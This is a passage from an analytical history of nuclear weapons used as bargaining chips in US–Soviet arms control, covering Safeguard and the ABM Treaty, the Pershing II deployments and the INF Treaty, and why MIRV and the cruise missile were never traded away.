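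While they waited for the details, Nixon tried to keep Safeguard believable. He asked leading senators not to undercut him by opposing it, and he insisted that the White House quash any story that he or his officials doubted the program, as Garrity and Mahan found in his secret tape recordings. He also had the delegation propose that the United States keep four sites and the Soviet Union one. Nixon knew that Smith's team thought this was hopeless, but he wanted an offer that matched his budget request, and he hoped to make Moscow worry that Safeguard would grow into a defence of the whole country. Smith presented the proposal on 26 March. The Soviet delegates found it absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to the limit the two sides had largely agreed on.

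On 20 May the two governments announced that they would work that year on an ABM agreement and, "together with" it, agree on certain limits on offensive weapons. The Soviet side had dropped its demand to settle defences first and had stopped insisting that the capital-only limit was already decided. The United States had given up the comprehensive treaty it originally wanted and would settle for a temporary freeze. Kissinger had casually agreed to leave submarine missiles out of that freeze, and he spent part of the next year trying to reverse the concession.

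Laird warned Nixon the day before the announcement that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get ABM money from Congress. A bargaining chip that depends on annual votes can lose value as soon as the negotiation starts to go well, because legislators see less reason to pay for a weapon that is about to be given up.

### What each side gave up

Agreeing on the number of sites took another year. The Americans reduced their proposal from four sites for themselves to three and then two, with one for Moscow, while the Soviet delegation kept asking for equality. In April 1972, three members of the delegations outlined a compromise on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland. A few days later in Moscow, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, irritated Kissinger by reading it aloud to him as an American proposal.

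The treaty allowed each side two ABM sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend an ICBM field. Each site could have up to 100 launchers, all within a radius of 150 kilometres. Neither side could build a defence of its whole territory, or develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The treaty also limited radars, so that neither side could quietly prepare a larger system. Each side would use its own satellites and similar means to check the other's compliance. Either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. In a 1974 protocol, both sides gave up the right to a second site.

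For the United States, this meant abandoning ten of the twelve Safeguard sites, including Malmstrom, where work had begun. It kept Grand Forks, which was nearly complete, and the right to build a site defending Washington, which Congress declined to fund. The agreements stopped none of its offensive programs, including MIRV. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), the talking points that Kissinger's staff prepared for defending the agreements, states plainly, "We could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances."

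The Soviet Union gave up the option of a nationwide defence. For five years it also had to freeze its ICBM launchers, including those for the heavy SS-9, and stay within 62 modern missile submarines carrying 950 missiles. It had to retire older missiles to reach even that number. Kissinger's staff estimated that without the agreement it could have had 80 to 85 such submarines, with more than 1,000 missiles, by the end of the five years. They were less sure how much the ICBM freeze had gained, and conceded, in notes written to sell the agreement, that perhaps the Soviet Union had not intended to build more. Each side may therefore have given up mainly weapons it would not have built.

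Nitze objected that the limit on ABM systems was permanent while the freeze on missiles was temporary, so the United States was giving up its leverage for something that would expire. If Congress then cut what remained of Safeguard, Moscow would have no reason to reduce its heavy missiles in the next round. By 1975 the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-18, a heavy ICBM able to destroy Minuteman silos. In *SALT I* (1978), Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary, judged the ABM Treaty a clear gain and the failure to restrain offensive weapons the main shortcoming. The Senate approved the treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and the following month Kenneth Rush, Packard's successor at the Pentagon, called Safeguard a "catalyst" for the agreements (U.S. Army, *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*).

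### Whether Safeguard bought the treaty

Rush's claim covers two Soviet concessions, limits on ABM systems and a freeze on offensive missiles, and the evidence is not equally good for both. Moscow quickly accepted tight ABM limits in 1970, repeated its acceptance that August, and later asked for a treaty covering only ABM systems. It resisted linking those limits to offensive weapons and agreed only in 1971. If Safeguard led to either concession, it was more likely the missile freeze.

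Moscow had its own reasons to lose interest in missile defence, so Safeguard need not have been its only reason for wanting ABM limits. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had significantly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognized that a determined attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. This was an American inference, not a Soviet statement, but it fits the change from Kosygin's indignation in 1967 to the worries about destabilizing defences that his negotiators expressed in the first round of talks, in late 1969.

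Moscow may also have feared American technology in general more than Safeguard in particular. If so, the senators who wanted to fund only research had a point, since research alone would have kept that fear alive. The negotiating record is inconclusive, but it suggests that the Soviets worried more about a large American deployment than about exotic research. The Americans asked for limits on future systems such as lasers, which a government worried mainly about American inventiveness should have welcomed. Yet the Soviet delegation resisted until January 1972, arguing that no serious treaty had ever prohibited "something unknown". The Soviets themselves proposed the ban on defending national territory, which ruled out anything like the full Safeguard system.

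The narrow Senate majorities for Safeguard must have reduced what Moscow would concede for it, and Nitze thought Soviet negotiators adjusted their tactics to the close votes. But Safeguard still had bargaining value, because the two sites under construction were fairly safe in Congress and included large radars on which the United States could later have built a wider defence. Soviet planners also had to decide years in advance how many missiles they would need to get through such a defence. Even a small chance that it would be built could therefore have justified a modest concession, which is roughly what the United States received.

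Moscow was under other pressures besides Safeguard in the spring of 1971. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement on the status of Berlin, and Kissinger was ready to delay it until he got what he wanted on SALT. He also thought that Nixon's approach to China gave Washington room to manoeuvre. The tapes show what he and Nixon believed about their leverage, but they can't show which part of it influenced the Politburo. The American documents support, at most, the conclusion that Safeguard helped to get a temporary freeze, and it is uncertain how much the Soviet Union gave up by accepting it.

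### The end of the treaty

According to the dates usually given, the army declared the Grand Forks site fully operational on 1 October 1975, the House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and it shut down in February 1976. Woolf instead writes that it operated briefly in 1974. The Soviet Union, and then Russia, kept the system around Moscow.

Laird and Packard had never meant to give up missile defence for good. In Maurer's account, they and their allies in the administration accepted the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet deployments while American research continued and the politics at home improved. They kept the right to test at agreed ranges and to research new technologies, and they insisted on the withdrawal clause over the objections of Soviet delegates, who thought it unnecessary. By the late 1990s many people who shared their outlook believed that the technology was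 ready, and missiles in smaller states such as North Korea had given them a new reason to want missile defences. President Clinton tried to amend the treaty to allow more American defences, but Russia refused. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

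## A stated price and a deadline: Pershing II, cruise missiles and the 1987 INF Treaty

Safeguard depended on a vote in Congress every year, and the missiles that the United States began sending to Europe in 1983 also depended on the governments of five allied countries. But NATO had announced the missiles four years earlier, and from 1981 Washington publicly offered to cancel them if the Soviet Union scrapped all its own missiles of the same class. The Soviet Union agreed in 1987.

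### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of December 1979

The Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20 in 1977. This accurate, vehicle-launched ballistic missile carried three warheads and had a range of 5,000 kilometres, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). From Soviet territory it could hit targets across Western Europe but not the American mainland.

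NATO relied on nuclear threats to deter an invasion, because the Soviet Union and its allies had much larger conventional forces. Many of the American nuclear weapons in Europe had short ranges and were based near the likely front line in West Germany, so using them would have devastated the country NATO was trying to defend. Long-range weapons in the United States could reach Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union could then retaliate against American cities. By the late 1970s some allies doubted that a president would run that risk for them, and President Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb in 1978 had added to their doubts. The SS-20 made the problem worse, because the Soviet Union could now respond to a battlefield nuclear strike by hitting Western Europe while sparing the United States. The president would then have to choose between backing down and starting an intercontinental war.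 Strategists called this danger "decoupling".

On 12 December 1979 the NATO allies, without France, decided to deploy 108 launchers for Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, all with single warheads. They also backed an American offer to negotiate limits on such missiles, as NATO's *Special Meeting of Foreign and Defence Ministers* (1979) records. This combination of deployment and negotiation became known as the dual-track approach. All the Pershing IIs would go to West Germany. Britain would take 160 cruise missiles, Italy 112, West Germany 96, and Belgium and the Netherlands 48 each. The first missiles would arrive in late 1983, and NATO said it was waiting to leave time for a treaty that might make them unnecessary.

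The decision set a deadline but did not specify what Soviet concessions would cancel the deployment. The ministers said that deterrence required a commitment to deploy. They also said that successful arms control could "modify the scale" of NATO's requirements, but did not say that it could eliminate them. As Woolf points out, the allies would have had the same problem without the SS-20, because NATO's weapons in Europe would still have had short ranges and American cities would still have been exposed.

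This made the third condition, that the owner can give the weapon up, only partly true in 1979. NATO could probably have traded away some of the 572 missiles without much trouble. But the first few to arrive would do most to reassure the allies, so NATO would have wanted much larger concessions for giving up those than for giving up the last few. A Soviet official who read the communiqué closely might have concluded that concessions would shrink the deployment but not prevent it.

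### Offers before the deadline, 1980–1983

In early discussions in 1980, the Carter administration proposed equal limits on both sides' missiles. The Soviet Union proposed freezing medium-range forces in Europe at their existing numbers, which would have left every SS-20 in place and cancelled every new American missile.

On 18 November 1981 President Reagan announced the "zero option". The United States would cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* put the Soviet share at 333 SS-20s and 280 of the older missiles; the United States would give up only missiles it planned to deploy. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds".

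The officials Cooper interviewed disagree about how serious the offer was. It came from Richard Perle, a hawkish assistant secretary of defense, and some of his former colleagues still suspect that he chose terms Moscow was sure to reject. Two others remembered that Japan objected to any deal that would shift SS-20s from Europe to Asia, which gave Washington a practical reason to make the ban worldwide. Cooper describes the worldwide ban as a new American demand in 1985, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency dates it to Reagan's original offer. Washington had in fact returned to that offer after the missiles arrived, rather than increasing its demands as Cooper's date would imply.

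Moscow answered the zero option by proposing a limit of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side in and around Europe, with British and French weapons counted toward NATO's total. This would have left no room for the new American missiles. The Soviet Union had a point, since a British warhead would do as much damage as an American one, but Washington refused to bargain over its allies' forces.

In July 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva and privately worked out a compromise. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy a limited number of cruise missiles, and the Soviet Union would sharply reduce its SS-20s, as *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* recounts. Nitze thought giving up the Pershing II would be a small loss. According to Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, the missile could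 not reach Moscow, and other American missiles already covered the targets it could hit.

Both governments rejected the compromise. In Washington, Perle opposed it vehemently, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger persuaded Reagan not to sacrifice the Pershing II. According to *Time*, the Kremlin had probably calculated that it could hold out for no American missiles. Edward Rowny, who led the American team in the parallel talks on long-range weapons, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that Moscow had refused first. He was greatly relieved, because he believed that the United States would never have got a satisfactory treaty if it had given up the Pershing II.

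A deal may well have been possible in 1982, since two experienced negotiators thought these terms worth taking back to their governments. But each side expected to do better by waiting. Washington expected a stronger bargaining position once its missiles were in place, and Moscow hoped the allies would refuse to host them.

As the deadline approached, both sides improved their offers. In March 1983 Washington said it would accept any equal number of warheads between zero and 572. When the Soviet delegation would not name a figure, the Americans suggested several between 50 and 450. Moscow rejected them all, because any number above zero would have allowed the United States to deploy some missiles.

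The Soviet Union had 243 SS-20s within range of Western Europe and had offered to reduce them to 162, the number of British and French missiles by its own count. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, lowered the offer to about 140, according to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*. In November Kvitsinsky sounded Nitze out on a further cut, but NATO would still have to cancel its entire deployment in return. Washington told Nitze to refuse. Time reported that the next day Soviet ambassadors told the five countries due to receive the missiles that Nitze himself had proposed a reduction to 120. Nitze had feared such a trick, which might have caused confusion in the West German parliament.

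The deadline produced Soviet concessions. In three years, Moscow went from offering to keep every SS-20 in Europe to discussing the removal of about half. But the offers were less generous than they looked. The Soviet Union deployed over 100 more SS-20s during the talks. When Andropov promised in August 1983 to "liquidate" surplus missiles, he meant only one missile for each surplus launcher, so the Soviet Union would keep any spares.

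Moscow also had good reason to hold out for complete cancellation. All the governments that had agreed to take the missiles faced elections before the deployment dates, and large crowds protested against the missiles across Western Europe. An American paper, the Reagan Library's *Soviet Public Diplomacy on INF* (1983), concluded that the Soviet Union wanted to stop the deployment "altogether" rather than reduce or delay it.

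### The walkout and the return

The allied governments kept to the plan, and the first missiles arrived in November 1983. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on 23 November. Moscow then announced counter-deployments and in 1984 began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases. Each side believed it was restoring a balance the other had upset. Raymond Garthoff, the former SALT official, later wrote that each side took steps for its own security that the other saw as a threat (quoted in Burr 2009, *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*).

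The United States kept deploying missiles while there were no negotiations, and by the end of 1984 it had 102 in service in Europe, 54 of them Pershing IIs. On 22 November 1984 the Soviet Union, now under Konstantin Chernenko, agreed to new talks on nuclear and space weapons. When Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko met Secretary of State George Shultz in January 1985, he asked for a halt to the deployment but did not make talks conditional on removing the missiles already in place. Negotiations resumed in Geneva on 12 March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev succeeded Chernenko.

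### Gorbachev's concessions, 1985–1987

At first the Soviet position hardly changed. Moscow still wanted to keep SS-20s to match British and French forces while the United States kept no comparable missiles in Europe. It also offered to trade its recent counter-deployments for the American missiles, an offer the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency considered a step backwards.

The first real movement came in October 1985, when Gorbachev said in Paris that an agreement on these missiles need not wait for one on long-range or space weapons. His negotiators then suggested informally that the United States could keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe for a time if it removed every Pershing II. In January 1986, as part of a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by 2000, Gorbachev offered to remove every SS-20 from Europe if the United States removed its missiles. He no longer asked to keep some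 SS-20s to match British and French forces, though he wanted both countries to promise not to enlarge those forces. By September he had dropped that demand too.

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in principle on 100 warheads each, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev made the deal depend on limits on space weapons and did not drop that condition until February 1987.

That left the last 100 warheads and the shorter-range missiles, with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet Union had many of these missiles in service and the United States had none. In Moscow in April 1987, Shultz insisted on the right to build up to the Soviet number. Gorbachev offered to scrap the whole class instead. He included the new SS-23, even though the Soviet side maintained that its range was only 400 kilometres, and Soviet officers criticized him heavily for it. According to the National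 Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), he also agreed for the first time to a worldwide ban on both classes, but Shultz does not seem to have understood this and probably had no authority to pursue it. NATO took until June to endorse the ban. Chancellor Helmut Kohl of West Germany was the most favourable and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, the most doubtful. Gorbachev publicly accepted the ban on 22 July.

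Washington then had to show that it could give up its own weapons. The Pentagon had suggested shortening the range of the Pershing IIs and handing them to West Germany, and Weinberger wanted to keep some missiles with non-nuclear warheads. Reagan overruled him, and the United States agreed not to convert its missiles or transfer them to anyone. West Germany also owned 72 older Pershing IAs, but the United States held their warheads. The Americans refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons, but on 26 August Kohl announced that he would dismantle them once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated theirs. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

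### What the treaty removed

The treaty gave both sides three years to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists what they destroyed:

| Range | Soviet missiles | American missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000–5,500 km | 889 (654 SS-20, 149 SS-4, 6 SS-5, 80 SSC-X-4) | 677 (234 Pershing II, 443 GLCM) |
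| 500–1,000 km | 957 (718 SS-12, 239 SS-23) | 169 (Pershing IA) |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Some accounts give a lower Soviet total, such as Woolf's figure of about 1,750. The totals differ because they use different dates and because some leave out the SSC-X-4, a cruise missile that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987), which reproduces the figures the two governments exchanged for 1 November 1987, lists 826 longer-range and 926 shorter-range Soviet missiles, or 1,752 in total. It lists 84 SSC-X-4s separately, which bring the total to 1,836. An update in June 1988 raised it to 1,846.

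These totals include many missiles in storage. In November 1987 the Soviet Union had 405 SS-20s deployed, with three warheads each, and the United States had 429 single-warhead missiles deployed, counting spares. None of the American missiles had yet reached the Netherlands. Both sides removed and kept the nuclear explosives before destroying the missiles and launchers.

A complete ban was easier to check than a limit. If each side had kept 100 warheads, an inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was permitted. Under the ban, any SS-20 found after the deadline was a violation. The United States used this argument in 1987 to press Gorbachev to give up the last 100 warheads.

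The treaty was the first between the two countries to allow inspections on each other's territory. Inspectors checked the initial declarations, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a factory at Votkinsk in Russia that had assembled SS-20s, and a Soviet team did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II motors. By June 1994 the Americans had carried out more than 450 inspections, not counting the permanent watch at Votkinsk. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

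### Why Moscow accepted zero

ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), drawn from an oral history of American diplomacy, attributes the INF Treaty to NATO's unity, Gorbachev's rise to power and a Soviet judgment that losing a whole class of missiles was better than living with the Pershing II. It is hard to say how much each mattered.

Cooper's interviewees emphasize the deployments. Ronald Lehman, who had been on the National Security Council staff, told him that the Soviets "began to get serious in 1985", even before Gorbachev took over, because they realized that they had failed to block the Pershing II. Another official called the deployments "absolutely essential". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency reached a similar conclusion in a 1988 history it wrote for the senators considering the treaty. But the agency's chronology supports Lehman only in part. Moscow agreed to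 return to the talks before Gorbachev took over, so his leadership cannot explain that decision. But its negotiators then repeated their old position and, in the agency's view, deliberately slowed down in the summer of 1985. The substantive concessions began in October, seven months after Gorbachev took office.

There is better evidence that Moscow badly wanted the American missiles gone. The National Security Archive writes that the Soviet leadership found them especially threatening because they could reach Soviet targets so quickly, and that the Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, though it objected to losing the shorter-range missiles. The interim offers of 1985 and 1986 are further evidence, since they would have let some cruise missiles stay but no Pershing IIs. Cooper writes that the deployment allowed a short-warning attack on command posts in Moscow, but Time had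 reported that the Pershing II could not fly that far. Soviet planners could hardly risk assuming that the lower estimate of its range was right.

This also makes the treaty less one-sided than it looks from the totals. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles, but only the American ones could reach the other superpower's territory.

Woolf's strongest argument is that the same missiles had the opposite effect on Gorbachev's predecessors, who walked out of the talks when the deployment began. If the missiles were enough to produce a treaty, they should have produced one in 1984. She gives much of the credit to Gorbachev's wish to reform the Soviet Union and reduce its military burden. His concessions in 1987 support her view. He gave up a missile that his own side considered outside the treaty's range and offered more thorough inspections than Washington was prepared for.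 A leader who wanted only to remove the Pershing II, with as few concessions as possible, would have bargained harder.

The available Politburo records mostly concern the decision in February 1987 to stop linking these missiles to space weapons. Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued for it in a long memorandum on the 25th, saying that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan and that only a major Soviet initiative would get an agreement from him before he left office. He added that a bold offer would limit the damage to the Soviet Union's image in Europe when it resumed nuclear testing the next day. The National Security Archive finds it surprising that he did not base his case on Soviet security. At the Politburo meeting on the 26th, Gorbachev complained that the talks were "coming to a dead end", and Gromyko suggested separating out the SS-20s, though he admitted that this would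 be a step backwards (National Security Archive, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*).

These arguments explain the timing of the treaty better than its terms. By February 1987 Gorbachev had already offered to remove every SS-20 from Europe, and the Politburo was deciding whether to make that deal without waiting for other agreements. Records from the autumn of 1984 and the winter of 1985–86, when Moscow decided to return to the talks and then to offer zero in Europe, would be better evidence of the American missiles' effect. One hint of that effect comes from 9 July 1987, when Gorbachev defended giving up the SS-23 by telling the Politburo that it would "deliver a blow" to the Pershings in West Germany.

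Before the deadline, the West European peace movement weakened NATO's position by giving Moscow hope that it could stop the missiles without making concessions. After 1985, Gorbachev had a reason to make concessions because he wanted the goodwill of the West European public. Yakovlev was thinking of European opinion when he recommended the February initiative, as was Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze when he supported it in the Politburo.

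Public opinion probably also held Western governments to their offer. For six years they had defended an unpopular deployment by promising to cancel it if the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles. When Gorbachev agreed, governments that privately doubted they should give up the missiles could not easily refuse. Some supporters of the zero option may have expected it to fail at first, but repeating it in public made it a commitment. That commitment assured the Soviet Union that its concessions could stop the deployment entirely, which the 1979 communiqué had not done.

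The deployments look necessary for this treaty but not sufficient. Moscow insisted on keeping at least 120 SS-20s in Europe while it still hoped the deployments would never happen. Gorbachev might have made some reductions anyway to save money and improve relations, but there is no sign that he would have scrapped the whole force without getting rid of the American missiles in return.

### After August 2019

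The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Surf Wiki's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* dates Russia's withdrawal to 4 August 2025. By then the United States was planning to station conventional missiles of the formerly banned ranges in Germany. Cooper wants the United States to send more to Europe and Asia as leverage for a new agreement with Russia and China, although his proposed limits would cover only nuclear-armed missiles of those ranges.

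## Entrenchment: why MIRV and the cruise missile were not traded

The United States said what concession it would accept for its missiles in Europe two years before the first one arrived. It never did this for MIRV, and did not at first for the long-range cruise missile, and both became harder to give up as work on them continued. A program becomes entrenched when it gains supporters and uses that make its owner unwilling or unable to trade it. In the three-number model, entrenchment raises K, the smallest concession the owner would accept, and can leave no room for a deal.

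### How a program becomes harder to trade

Spending alone raises K, because finishing a half-built weapon costs less than building a new one. The armed services raise it further when they train crews for the weapon and give it a mission. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, a study of how American politics limits arms control, points out that the Pentagon's job is to provide weapons and military options, so its officials resist agreements that take them away. Contractors, and the members of Congress whose districts depend on them, also have an obvious interest in keeping a program going, though Miller's argument does not rely on them.

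Once military planners have assigned warheads to targets, a president who trades the warheads away has to accept that some targets will go uncovered. A technical lead also makes a weapon more attractive to keep, because it is worth more when the rival has nothing like it. And a president may promise a weapon to officials or senators in return for their support for a treaty about something else, so that trading the weapon later would break the promise.

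Some of these causes raise the weapon's value to the country, while others only increase what the president must concede at home to trade it away. Suppose a president values a missile at 20, but can't get a treaty approved without promising the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, a new program that he considers a loss of 10. He now needs a foreign concession worth at least 30, although he still values the missile at 20.

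### MIRV's first justification

President Johnson authorized the MIRV program in January 1965. According to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), the official reason was the danger of Soviet missile defences. MIRV could exhaust an ABM system's interceptors without requiring more missiles, and it was also a cheap way to add firepower.

MIRV was officially justified by Soviet missile defences, so the United States could possibly have traded it for an agreement that stopped them. Gerard Smith, soon to lead the American delegation to SALT, made this argument in 1969. He wanted both sides to "stop where we are", with no more ICBM launchers, no MIRVs and no ABM systems. His agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9, so that 400 missiles could deliver 3,200 warheads against Minuteman. Two of Kissinger's advisers came to support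 the idea, and in June even Defense Secretary Laird accepted that a MIRV ban would be in the American interest. By September he had changed his mind, arguing that the United States could not monitor Soviet work on missile defence well enough.

The two sides had to agree on any MIRV ban before either had tested enough to have a working system, because satellites and radars could detect flight tests but not the number of warheads on a missile already in its silo. The United States had flown seven tests by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more for the next twelve months. When Senator Edward Brooke proposed a moratorium on testing that spring, Kissinger advised Nixon that it would limit his options.

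MIRV began as an answer to Soviet missile defences, but some officials eventually came to see those defences as a useful argument for MIRV. In July 1970 David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote that the Pentagon would have less trouble justifying MIRV to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a missile defence around Moscow.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 then limited the Soviet Union to 200 interceptor launchers. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, calculated that the missiles the United States could keep under SALT I would carry about 5,900 warheads, far more than such a defence could stop. But by then, giving up MIRV would have made SALT I much harder for the administration to defend to Congress. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 ICBMs and the United States 1,054, and the main justification for this gap was the American lead in warheads and accuracy, according to *SALT II*, the official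 history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

There is less evidence that targeting plans entrenched MIRV. Pentagon officials wanted to be able to strike selected Soviet military targets without launching everything, and they relied on Minuteman for this. But James Schlesinger, who championed such limited strikes and became defense secretary in 1973, was not attached to MIRV for its own sake. In August 1974 he told Kissinger that a lead in MIRVs was worth little if the missiles lacked accuracy and payload. He complained that the submarine-launched Poseidon, which carried MIRVs, could not destroy a Soviet silo.

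### The proposals of April 1970

Each government proposed a MIRV ban when full negotiations opened in Vienna in April 1970. The American version banned testing and deployment but not production, and required on-site inspection. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but not testing, and did not provide for inspections.

Each proposal favoured the side that made it. The United States was a few months from finishing its tests, and the Soviet Union did not begin its own until 1973. The American terms would have let the United States produce and store its weapon while preventing the Soviet Union from testing one. The Soviet terms would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing while forbidding the United States to build what it had designed. Washington also could not have checked what Soviet factories were making.

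Kieninger argues that the White House included on-site inspection because it knew Moscow would refuse. In his account, Nixon needed a proposal that would satisfy Congress but did not want it to succeed. The Senate had voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution to suspend deployment of offensive and defensive weapons. Smith's agency, the State Department, Kissinger's own scientific advisers and an advisory committee under John McCloy all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. McCloy, who had served in several administrations, complained to Nixon in June that the inspection requirement made the American offer look unreasonable. He also doubted that MIRV would still be negotiable later if it dropped out of the main talks.

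However, the demand for inspection predated Nixon. The Joint Chiefs had insisted on it in 1967, when Johnson's officials first discussed a ban on testing. They may have had the same motive, but some of them may have distrusted satellites.

The first MIRV deployment came in June 1970, when Minuteman III missiles went into service while the delegations were still in Vienna. Kieninger dates it to 1971 or 1972. The United States also finished its MIRV tests that summer, after which a test ban would not have benefited the Soviet Union.

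### Whether MIRV was ever on offer

Smith and Kissinger later explained the failure differently, and Miller compares their accounts in a footnote. Kissinger acknowledged that the Pentagon passionately supported MIRV but blamed the Soviet side for preventing a serious discussion. Smith concluded with regret that "we had not been willing seriously to negotiate for a MIRV ban", mainly, he thought, because the American military had no interest in one. Both men had a stake in the explanation, since Smith had argued for a ban and lost, and Kissinger had helped to defeat him.

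The American records support Smith's claim that Washington was unwilling. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRV was the only issue "we really want to hold the line on", and he barred the delegation from raising it at the exploratory talks in Helsinki that winter. But the records also suggest that Smith put too much blame on the military. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRV themselves, because the United States had lost its superiority in numbers and they hoped to keep an advantage in technology. Miller gives military opposition more weight, writing that the two men thought the Joint Chiefs and Laird would demand too much in return for accepting a ban. Both accounts can be true, since Nixon had little reason to make concessions to the military for a ban he didn't want.

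If Nixon valued MIRV highly from the start, his refusal to trade it is not quite a case of entrenchment. The change is clearer when he is compared with Johnson. In 1967 Defense Secretary McNamara opposed the program, and State Department experts proposed a ban on testing new weapons that would have stopped it. Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to consider a ban but kept quiet about it to avoid a fight with the military. They instructed the delegation for the talks planned for 1968 to refer any Soviet proposal on MIRV to Washington. Raymond Garthoff believed that they would have proposed a complete ban on MIRV and ABM systems if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks. A year later Nixon was president, the tests were well advanced and the program had many more defenders.

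Kissinger's explanation also has some support. The Soviet delegates did not raise MIRV in Helsinki, although Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress and the public to force the Americans to raise it. Moscow had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when it was far behind, and in 1969 the CIA detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program. Kieninger, who relies on American sources, admits that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted Smith's plan. Nixon never let Smith present it, and the United States never made an offer that it expected Moscow to accept, so it never found out what concessions it could have won by trading MIRV.

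Within three years Kissinger badly wanted limits on MIRV. In March 1973 he told Alexis Johnson, the new head of the delegation, that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". He said equal numbers would not help because they would make it "a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had, and Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In April 1974 he was considering whether to offer up the B-1 bomber or the Trident submarine instead.

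An American promise to forgo MIRV would have been most valuable to Moscow before 1970, when only the United States was close to having it, but that was also when American officials most wanted to keep it. A technical lead makes both sides value a weapon more, and a country that expects its lead to last sees no urgency to trade the weapon away. In June 1972 Kissinger assured senators that the United States would stay ahead in warheads for the five years of SALT I, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs of its own. In November 1974 the two sides agreed at Vladivostok to a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, which limited both programs but allowed them to continue.

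### The cruise missile's origin as a bargaining chip

In June 1972, within a month of signing SALT I, the United States announced that it would develop a long-range nuclear cruise missile for submarines. Huisken (1980), in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, holds Laird and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, mainly responsible, and says neither had a convincing military case for it. Laird wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its buildup. Foster worried that Soviet air defences might become able to shoot down ballistic warheads, and thought a small, low-flying weapon would be a good backup.

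The United States also had a clear bargaining motive for developing a cruise missile. The Soviet Union already had cruise missiles on its ships and submarines, and early in SALT I it had apparently refused to discuss them. American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable. In Huisken's view, the Soviet missiles were only a marginal strategic threat, so this was originally a modest plan to bring them into the talks.

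The United States may have had a chance to ban such cruise missiles before it started building one. At a congressional hearing, Senator Harold Hughes asked the Pentagon whether the Soviet Union had tentatively accepted an American proposal for a mutual ban in late 1970. The Pentagon replied only that the two sides had discussed cruise missiles of intercontinental range. If the Soviet Union had tentatively accepted, the expensive new program reopened a question the two sides had nearly settled.

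The missile turned out much better than its sponsors had reason to expect. It was about 20 feet long and 21 inches wide, to fit a torpedo tube, and on radar it looked no larger than a seagull. It flew at about 530 miles per hour, often less than 200 feet above the ground. A missile that flies for hours drifts off course, so this one checked its position against the terrain. Its computer stored grids of ground heights, measured by satellite, for areas along the route. When the missile approached one of these areas, its radar altimeter measured the ground below, and the computer compared the readings with the grid and corrected the course. Its designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of its target after flying more than 2,000 miles.

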